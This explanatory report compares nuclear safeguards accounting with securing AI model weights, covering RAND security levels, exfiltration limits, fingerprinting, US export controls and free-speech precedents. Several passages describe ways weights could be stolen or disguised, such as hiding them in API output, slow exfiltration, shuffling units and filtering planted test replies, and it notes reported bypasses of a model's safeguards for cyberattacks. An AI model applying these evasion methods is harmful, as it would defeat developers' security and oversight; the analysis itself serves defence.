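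Filtering training data is poorly suited to coding. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking exercises mostly because of general problems: it managed its time poorly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Fixing those faults to improve a programming assistant would also make the model better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute lists offensive hacking among the subjects that developers could filter, and leaving out descriptions of known attacks might help a little. But the model would still be able to read and write code, because legitimate users want that ability.

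Virology is not perfectly separate from the rest of biology either. Rathi and Radford's filter for medicine slightly reduced their models' knowledge of biology. In the protein study, retroviruses alone accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss on one test, so that study's filter gave very uneven protection. A stricter filter would remove more of what vaccine researchers need.

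Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that might reduce this conflict. During training, the developer concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights, then deletes that part before publishing the model. Approved researchers could use the complete version through the developer's servers, much as a country can export reactor fuel while keeping its enrichment plant at home.

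## Nuclear material accounting applied to copies of weights

A developer that publishes a filtered model and keeps the complete one on its own servers has to be sure nobody takes the complete one. Governments have the same worry about uranium and plutonium, and deal with it largely by bookkeeping. Each plant records how much material it holds, and IAEA inspectors compare the records with what is there. These checks, together with seals and cameras, are called safeguards.

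### What inspectors look for

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for most safeguards agreements, sets the aim of detecting in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material to weapons or "for purposes unknown". The last phrase means that inspectors don't have to prove that a state is building a bomb. The agreement also aims to deter diversion, since a state that expects early discovery has less reason to try.

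A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make one bomb. The IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched below 20 per cent, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would still have to enrich the uranium and would lose some uranium-235 in the waste. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they are not critical masses.

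How soon inspectors need to detect a diversion depends on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The glossary gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for material in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. An advisory group proposed numerical goals of this kind in 1977. According to NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

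Accounting is the main method, while seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. An unbroken seal indicates that nobody has opened a container since the last inspection. For example, some reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, and inspectors don't need to measure the fuel in the core if it has stayed under seal.

### The material balance

Operators divide their plants into areas, measure whatever enters or leaves each one, and periodically take stock of what is inside. They then calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

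MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant handles only separate items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the difference between its recorded and physical inventory should be zero, and anything else is a mistake or a theft. Plants that process powders, liquids or gases almost never get zero, because every measurement has some error and a little material sticks to the pipes.

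A hypothetical reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 570 kg at the final stocktaking. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg, or nearly four significant quantities of 8 kg each. The IAEA expects the balance at this type of plant to have a standard error of 1 per cent, which is 80 kg here. A gap of 30 kg is therefore ordinary, though it could also be the plutonium for three bombs. At any such plant that handles more than 800 kg a year, the standard error exceeds one significant quantity.

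Inspectors usually treat a gap as significant if it is more than two or three standard errors from zero. With the limit at two, the plant in the example would raise an alarm only if its accounts showed more than 160 kg missing. Measurement error alone would cause an alarm in 2.3 per cent of years. If a thief took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only to 2.9 per cent. It would reach 50 per cent only if the thief took 160 kg, enough for twenty bombs.

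More frequent stocktaking makes a sudden theft easier to detect. If the plant closed its balance every month and kept the error at 1 per cent, the standard error would fall to about 7 kg and the alarm limit to 13 kg. Someone who took 8 kg at once would have a 21 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. But a thief who spread the 8 kg over the year would face only a 2.9 per cent chance each month. Frequent weighing also does not correct a scale that always reads slightly low. For plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the rules therefore allow enough inspection effort for inspectors to watch operations continuously.

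Even perfect accounts would cover only the material a state declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. In response to this and to later events in North Korea, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it give inspectors more information and access to more places, so they can look for undeclared material as well as check what was declared. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only for declared material.

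### Why the balance fails for weights

The balance equation works because material is conserved. If someone steals a kilogram of plutonium, the store holds a kilogram less. Reactors create plutonium and use up uranium, but operators can calculate those changes and enter them in the accounts.

Suppose a developer has twelve authorised copies of a model, and an intruder copies one of them. The developer started with twelve, recorded no receipts or shipments, and still has twelve, so none are unaccounted for. The account doesn't show the theft, even though counting files, unlike weighing plutonium, involves no measurement error.

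The closest nuclear equivalent is undeclared production, because the intruder has created a thirteenth copy that appears in nobody's records. Finding that copy would take the kind of search that the Additional Protocol allows. Such a search has a fair chance of success with uranium, because producing it requires a plant and raw material, and inspectors can swab surfaces for traces of the material. An extra copy of the weights would be harder to find because it requires only a disk.

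Checking for false records also becomes harder. If an operator removes plutonium and leaves the books unchanged, inspectors can detect the loss by measuring the containers. Copying a developer's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so inspectors would have to rely on the developer's logs. Relying on them is acceptable if the developer is the victim and wants accurate records. But safeguards exist because the state that keeps the books may be cheating, and a government that secretly passed a model to its army could also edit the logs.

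The idea of a significant quantity carries over more easily, because a thief needs only one complete copy, which can then be duplicated. Less data than a complete copy may also be enough. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, points out that a model still works fairly well when each weight takes up only 4 bits, and that a quarter of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume that the useful size of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. A cautious developer with a 1-terabyte file would therefore treat the loss of 100 gigabytes as significant.

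For model weights, on the IAEA's assumption that everything else is ready, conversion time is the time needed to load the file into the chips. A storage system that reads 5 gigabytes a second would load 1 terabyte in about three minutes. No inspection schedule could be timely by that standard. Learning of a theft a week later would still let the developer warn the people most at risk and close the gap in its security, but the developer could not get the weights back. To prevent the loss, it has to notice the copying and stop it before the transfer is complete.

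### What a developer can account for

Before a release, a developer can at least limit the number of copies and record access to them. RAND recommends keeping the weights in a few centrally managed places. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each new copy, and at most 20 people could make one. Every use of the weights would go into a log that staff can add to but not edit. The log would show which account opened the file and when, but not whether the account's owner was using it.

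Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, but a thief can copy the key too. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, short enough to write on a scrap of paper. Developers can reduce this risk by tying the key to particular hardware. In confidential computing, a chip must prove to a key server that it is genuine and running approved software before it receives the key. It then decrypts the weights inside protected memory, where even the machine's administrator cannot read them. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for routine use with large models. It also comes closest to restoring conservation, because if the weights work only on certain chips, the number of those chips limits the number of usable copies.

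A developer can also measure and limit the data leaving the machines that hold the weights. The table shows how long it would take, at various rates, to transfer a 1-terabyte file out, or just 100 gigabytes of it, which might be enough for a thief. The last three rows use RAND's example limits for researchers who need to run their own programs on the weights.

| Outgoing rate | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
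|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 3 months | 9 days |
| 50 accounts with 1 gigabyte a month each | 20 months | 2 months |
| One account with 1 gigabyte a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

At the speed of an ordinary data-centre link, the weights would be copied out before anyone read the day's logs. The monthly quota works well against one dishonest researcher but much less well against an intruder who has taken over all 50 accounts. RAND also suggests a stricter limit that keeps total yearly output below 1 per cent of the size of the weights. For this file that would be 10 gigabytes a year, whereas the 50 quotas add up to 600. All these limits depend on the model being large. A compressed model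 of 4 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop, would fit within one researcher's quota for four months.

Limits are harder to apply to the machines that serve customers, because these have to send out a great deal of data. Suppose a service produces a trillion tokens a week, at four bytes each. It sends out about 570 gigabytes of text a day. A thief who disguised the weights as answers and spread the theft over a year would add less than 3 gigabytes a day, or about half of one per cent. As at a reprocessing plant, the normal flow is so large that a slow theft disappears in its fluctuations. Developers have the advantage of being able to inspect the content. RAND recommends automatic checks for output that is not readable text and for unusual patterns in a customer's requests.

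The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The limits work better where researchers need only small results, such as a test score or a graph, than where they have to move large files all day, because a limit high enough for large files would also let the weights out. A network limit also does not stop someone from carrying out a disk, and unlike fissile material, a disk emits no radiation that a detector at the door could pick up. RAND therefore also recommends locked data centres and regular searches for unauthorised devices.

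### Security levels and where laboratories stand

RAND groups such measures into five security levels, according to the attackers they should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attackers | Weights kept only on servers, and regular searches for stray copies |
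| SL3 | Criminal groups and dishonest employees | A few central copies, and software that keeps users from reading the weights directly |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, and limits on output built into the hardware |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers |

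The higher levels also require separate layers of defence (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), each of which should hold if all the others fail. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on SL4 and SL5. Some believed the measures for SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

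There is little public evidence of which security level each laboratory meets. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that no laboratory's level is public. It adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, although this will probably become less common. A laboratory that allows this falls short of SL2. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The limits were part of protections aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, roughly those that SL3 covers. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which builds on RAND's work, appeared only in 2026, so specialists were still working out what the highest level requires in practice.

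Outsiders mostly have to rely on what a company says about its own security. The IAEA reports its conclusions about states every year, after its own inspectors have checked the accounts. A comparable inspectorate for AI could check locks, key servers and output limits, and it could hire a team to try to steal the weights, as RAND recommends that companies do themselves. It could then report how difficult a theft would be, but it could not verify that no theft had happened, which the IAEA tries to do for plutonium.

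### What remains after a release

Once a developer has published a model and anyone can use it, RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies. Under the IAEA's model agreement, nuclear safeguards instead end when the material is no longer usable because a plant has consumed it, diluted it beyond use or lost it in a form that nobody can practicably recover. Three methods can still provide some information about where a published model has gone.

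A file hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. A website that stores models could keep a list of forbidden hashes and block any file that matches. This would catch unaltered copies, but an uploader could get past it by changing one weight out of a trillion by the smallest possible amount, which has no noticeable effect on the model. Converting the weights to a lower precision, as many users do to save memory, also changes the hash.

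Investigators can use fingerprinting to find similarities that remain after a copy has been altered. One approach is to compare the weights themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so an adapted model stays close to its parent, whereas two models trained separately from random starting values have unrelated weights. The comparison can provide strong evidence that one model came from another, but the investigator needs both sets of weights.

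It is also possible to disguise the weights without changing what the model does. Many of a model's layers contain a row of internal units, each of which receives numbers, processes them and passes on a result. In the simplest case a layer calculates

y = B × g(A × x)

where x is the input, A and B are tables of weights, and g is a fixed function applied to each unit separately. If someone shuffles the rows of A and shuffles the columns of B in the same way, y is exactly the same as before, although the weights are now in different places in the file. An investigator can often undo the shuffle by matching up similar units. Distillation is a more thorough way to escape, because the new model has weights of its own.

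The other approach needs only the model's answers. Before publishing the model, the developer trains it to give odd replies to a few secret questions, and later puts those questions to a suspect service. If an unrelated model would give the expected reply to each question 1 per cent of the time, and the replies are independent, it would match on all five of a set of five questions with a probability of one in ten billion, so a full match would be strong evidence of copying. Failure to match is only weak evidence that the model is not a copy, because fine-tuning can erase the planted replies and an operator who suspects a test can filter them out. The method also works only on models that the investigator can question, which excludes one that a criminal group runs in private.

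Even a perfect fingerprint would show which model a set of weights came from, but not how many copies exist or where they are. Similarly, inspectors can link a uranium sample to a source by analyzing it, but they can't learn from the sample how much more material there is.

Hosting companies' records count downloads. One company may download the same model a hundred times for automatic tests, and one person may download it once and pass it to a thousand others, so the total is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of copies. Records are most useful in the first hours after an accidental release, when a company might still be able to contact everyone who has the file. They become less useful as people share copies among themselves, and a release over BitTorrent has no central record. Cloud companies also keep billing records. According to Ansari, the data they already collect include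 the types of chip a customer used, the hours and the network traffic. These data do not identify the weights that the customer was running.

### Counting chips instead

Chips are conserved, so the balance equation works for them. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, ships 500 and ends with 11,480. Twenty chips are missing. Because chips are separate items with serial numbers, this gap cannot be a measurement error, and someone has to explain it.

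An operator could explain it falsely by recording the twenty as scrap. Nuclear inspectors know the same trick, since a plant can hide a theft by overstating what it has thrown away, and they have to verify discards for that reason. Another trick is to fill the empty slots with dummies. The IAEA has a formula for the number of items that inspectors need to check at random in such a case:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

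Here N is the number of items, D is the number of dummies among them, and β is the risk the inspectors will accept of finding no dummies. For a centre with 10,000 chips and a β of 10 per cent, the inspectors have to check 23 chips if the operator has replaced 1,000 with dummies, roughly the number a training run might need. If the operator has replaced 100, they have to check 228.

Ansari argues that the equipment used for such checks need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also the IAEA's standard. That standard is realistic for large diversions but much harder to meet for small ones. Small diversions matter once weights are published, because a handful of chips can be enough to run a large model in compressed form. If an operator had replaced only four chips with dummies, inspectors would have to check 4,377 of the 10,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding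 even one.

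## Whether export control law can reach published weights

United States export control regulations determine which foreign buyers may have advanced chips. From January 2025 to November 2026, they also listed some model weights as controlled items. They never restricted weights that a developer had published, because American export law exempts nearly all published information.

### What the regulations cover

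The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. An analysis on Mondaq lists four ways an item can come under the EAR: it originates in the United States, it is exported from there, it is made abroad with more than a minimum share of American content, or it is the direct product of certain American technology or equipment. The fourth way allows the US government to restrict chips made in Taiwan.

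Whether an exporter needs a licence under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) depends on whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put the item on its control list, where the item is going, and what the recipient will do with it. BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for something the company could otherwise export without one. Sending a file abroad is an export, and so is releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export").

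Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, current to August 2026, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Weights that anyone may download from Hugging Face and pass on appear to meet this test. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro lets anyone redistribute the file, so its weights probably count as published. Weights probably would not count if their licence forbade users to pass them on.

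Other countries' controls have the same gap. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, exempts technology and software in the public domain. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does the same for nuclear technology. The exemption does little to weaken nuclear controls, because someone with a published paper on centrifuges must still do most of the work of building them, whereas most of the work of making a published model is already done.

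Commerce has made two exceptions to section 734.7. The older one concerns encryption software, which used to be controlled even when it was publicly available, according to the regulation reprinted in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001). Today most people who publish encryption source code have no further duty, although those who use non-standard cryptography still have to email the government a copy or a web address. The compiled program is also free of control if its source code is.

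The second exception, which Commerce added in 2020, keeps a file posted online under the EAR if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver. A weights file is similarly ready to load into a computer. If Commerce wanted to keep some published weights under control, it could model a rule on this exception.

The State Department's rules on weapons and their technical data, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, are stricter. Under these rules, information can enter the public domain through books, libraries and conferences, but public release in other forms counts only if the responsible government agency has approved it first. A developer who trained a model specifically to design or operate a weapon might fall under these rules, and posting the weights would not exempt the developer.

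### Control 4E091

BIS first listed model weights on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule on chips and data centres. In the preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces in part, BIS argued that advanced models could support cyberattacks and help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. The new entry on the control list was 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology.

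The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Exporting their weights required a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally refuse a licence for countries outside a short list of allies. According to Mondaq, BIS did not believe any existing model was large enough to qualify.

BIS exempted published weights, closed models trained with less computation than the largest published model, and closed models made by adding limited training to published weights. The limit on the added training was 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. The table shows how the entry would have worked if the largest published model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

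| Weights | Operations | Licence required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 8 × 10²⁵ | No | Below the threshold |
| Closed model | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No | Smaller than the largest published model |
| Closed model based on the published one | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | No | Only 10²⁵ of this is new training |
| Closed model | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No exemption applies |
| The same model, after its developer posts the weights | 5 × 10²⁶ | No | Published |

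The exemptions rested on the sensible idea that refusing foreigners something they can download is pointless. But they also made American controls depend on what others chose to publish. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model in the United States trained with fewer would have become free to export. The rule also measured a model's power only by its training operations, so a published model that used better algorithms to match a closed one trained with twice as many operations would not have lifted the controls on the closed one.

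Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American developer would have needed a licence to sell its weights to one company in India, but not to publish them for the whole world. This strange result was deliberate. In the copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the security conditions for data centres that BIS attached to the rule end with an exemption for the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

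Operators had to keep controlled weights under conditions much like those RAND had recommended. Approved data centres had to measure and limit how much data could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. For a 1-terabyte file, this rule covered any connection faster than about half a megabit a second.

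A foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad. It treated a data centre as a plant and the weights as its product, much as one version of the nuclear comparison treats chips as centrifuges. If the plant, or a major component of it, consisted of listed chips or computers subject to the EAR, weights above the threshold came under the EAR too, as did fine-tuned and compressed versions of them. A Chinese company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips would therefore have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, but could have published them without one.

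On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule on 15 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the congressional watchdog GAO, confirmed in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. So National Law Review was right in July to describe 4E091 as "still on the books" and to warn that Commerce could revive it without notice.

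A new BIS rule, mainly about chips and remote access to them, removed the export control entry for weights when it took effect on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. It also removed the foreign direct product rule for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce would have to write a new rule to restore either one. Commerce kept the foreign direct product rule for chips, so American export controls still apply to chips abroad but no longer to the weights that someone trains on them.

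### The June 2026 letters

Commerce controlled Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter while 4E091 was unused. The order of 12 June required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use the models. It reached the company at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mentions a limit of 90 minutes. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it cut off everyone.

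Commerce acted on reports that users could get past Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem, saying it had damaged trust.

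Commerce relied on two powers for the order, according to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get it.

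Mayer Brown found several difficulties with this. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name that item. Commerce also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the order applied to all foreigners. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern.

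Congress was already considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had argued for the bill, which suggests its officials had doubted whether they already had that power. The bill was still a proposal in mid-November, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the outgoing Congress does not pass it.

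Members of Congress questioned the order, which they saw as a significant new use of export controls, in a *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

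Commerce dropped the licence requirement before these questions were answered. Its letter of 26 June exempted the trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became available again the next day. Mythos stayed restricted, but foreigners no longer needed a licence to use it.

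The order worked, whatever its legal merits, because one company held the weights and could switch the models off for hundreds of millions of people. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, Commerce could not have recalled the copies. It would also have lost one of its two legal grounds, because section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR, which excludes published technology.

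### Publication as speech

If Commerce extended the exception for gun files to weights, a developer could challenge the extension on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which require people to get permission before they publish. Judges have not settled whether a weights file counts as speech. The nearest precedents concern encryption software, gun files and the hydrogen bomb.

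In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority judges held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing scheme gave officials unlimited discretion without prompt review by a judge. They did not decide whether object code, the version a machine runs, has the same protection. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never happened.

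Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In 2000 another appeals court agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government may still regulate code for what it does. Such a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed this test. A year later, a court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting it.

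The gun files came from Defense Distributed, a Texas group that in May 2013 posted plans for a plastic pistol that people could print at home. Within days the State Department ordered the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. The group sued, and in 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the case went on, without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that the group could still publish later if it won, but that nobody could recall files published in the meantime if the government won. The same reasoning favours delaying publication in a dispute over weights. The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued to stop it. The exception in section 734.7 followed in 2020.

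Nuclear secrecy law goes further than any of these rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design of nuclear weapons or the production of fissile material count as Restricted Data unless the government has declassified them. This applies even to an idea that a private citizen works out from public sources, so lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act also lets the government ask a court to stop publication.

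In March 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine called *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had used unclassified literature and interviews. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building such a bomb takes a large industrial effort, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether information can be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created.

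A developer defending published weights would have some good arguments. Researchers release weights to share their results, and others study them to learn how models work. In 2011 the Supreme Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech. That case was about pharmacy records that data companies sold to drug firms, so the developer could argue that weights don't need literary merit to count as speech. Requiring a licence to publish weights would also be a prior restraint of the kind that the California court rejected.

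The government would answer that nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn an idea from them. Software, not a person, sets the numbers during training, and their main use is to make a machine do something. On this view, weights are closer to the object code that the Bernstein court did not rule on. The government would add that the rule would still let the developer publish its ideas, including papers, training methods and criticism of the government.

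The outcome may depend largely on which danger the government cites. If it restricts a model because the model can break into computers by itself, it is regulating what the file does, as in the DVD case. If the concern is that the model would explain how to make a virus more infectious, the harm comes from the words the user reads, and the case looks more like *The Progressive*'s. A rule would have a fair chance in court if it covered only models shown by testing to have a severe capability, set short deadlines for officials and allowed quick appeals. Requiring a licence for all weights trained with more than a set number of operations would have a much poorer chance, because most of the weights it blocked would be harmless.

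Weights are easier to suppress lawfully than *The Progressive*'s article in one respect, because they give the recipient a working product and so the harm from publication is more direct. They are harder to suppress because Congress has passed nothing for AI like the statute on nuclear secrets that Judge Warren could rely on. A 2024 bill, the ENFORCE Act, would have given BIS clearer power over exports of AI systems. A House committee approved it, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

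### Whom the law could bind

The government has the most power over an American developer before it publishes a model's weights, but it currently uses little of that power. No export control entry for weights applied when Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and even 4E091 would have exempted the release had it been in force. The White House settled a voluntary review process for new models in August, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

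Commerce could still send such a developer a letter like Anthropic's before the upload. Commerce's legal position would be better in one respect, because letting foreigners download the file transfers the weights themselves, whereas answering questions over an API does not. The developer could reply that weights leave the EAR as soon as they are public, and Commerce could respond that they were still under the EAR when it sent the letter. An amendment to section 734.7 would settle that argument but not the constitutional one. Either way, the order would bind a known company with employees and assets in the United States while the company could still withhold the weights.

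Weights that an American company has already published lawfully are outside the EAR. Commerce could amend the regulations to control them again, but the new rule would mostly bind intermediaries. Hugging Face, an American company, would have to block foreign downloads or remove the file, and American cloud companies might have to stop supplying it to customers abroad. Copies on foreign sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, would remain. The rule would not require Americans to delete their copies, because export law governs sending things abroad or releasing them to foreigners, not possessing them. A takedown would make a dangerous model less convenient to find, which might deter casual users for a while.

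The best-known leak shows how little the law can do once weights are out. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone shared them over BitTorrent through the message board 4chan. Meta sent copyright notices asking websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating. The copyright claim was itself uncertain, because American law protects works by human authors and training software had produced the weights. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

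It is unclear whether leaked weights count as published under section 734.7. Its wording does not require the owner's consent, and in practice anyone could get the leaked LLaMA weights. But Meta's licence forbade researchers to pass the weights on, and a leaker can hardly lift a restriction that the owner imposed. If leaked weights do not count as published, they stay under the EAR. That would let the government prosecute an identifiable leaker who had sent them to a destination that required a licence, and put pressure on American hosts, but it would do nothing about a stranger with a copy.

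Trade secret law is better suited to theft. It can apply to the thief and to anyone who obtains the weights knowing they were stolen, and stealing for a foreign government is a separate federal crime. The company loses this protection once the secret becomes generally known. The protection survives if a foreign intelligence service keeps the weights to itself, but such a service is the defendant least likely to appear in an American court.

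Weights published in China, which include most of the strongest open models, are the hardest case for American law. The old foreign direct product rule could have covered them only while they stayed private. The United States can still attach conditions to the chips it exports. In January 2026, when Commerce opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China, it required commitments from AI services that used them, including one against undisclosed transfers of weights (Mayer Brown, 2026). A company that breaks its commitment risks losing access to future chips. But a publicly announced release is not undisclosed, and the condition does not apply to a developer that trains on other hardware.

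The US government could instead try to keep Chinese weights away from Americans. Putting a developer on the Entity List, as the Commerce Department did with Z.ai in January 2025, restricts what Americans may send to it but does not forbid them to download its models. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced that month would ban imports of AI technology from China. Foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1965 in a case about mailed communist propaganda. In January 2025 the Court did allow Congress to force the sale or closure of TikTok, mainly because the app collected Americans' data for a Chinese company. That reasoning is hard to apply to a model that runs on someone's own computer and sends nothing to China.

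The Chinese government could require permission before a release more easily than Washington could, since no Chinese court would protect a developer's right to publish. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China and do not single out the publication of weights. The government also keeps a catalogue of technologies that need an export licence. In August 2020, while TikTok's owner was under American pressure to sell the app, Beijing added personalised recommendation techniques to that catalogue, and it could add weights in the same way. Beijing could then stop Moonshot's next release, but it could not recover the copies of K3.1 Pro that people abroad have downloaded since November.

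## The hardware needed to run released weights

A state that has 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium still needs explosives, electronics and engineers to make a bomb, but none of these is as scarce as the uranium. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights still needs chips to generate every answer. How much of an obstacle this is depends on the intended use. Published specifications and speed tests allow a rough estimate of how many chips each use requires.

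### Fitting a model into memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights sit in memory that the chips can read quickly. The amount of memory it needs is

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working memory

Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion weights for its open-weight model Mistral Large 4. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, the file takes up 1,050 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the file needs 14 chips. At 4 bits per weight, the file takes up 525 gigabytes and needs seven. Data-centre servers usually contain eight such chips, so the 8-bit version needs two servers, while the 4-bit version runs on one with 115 gigabytes to spare.

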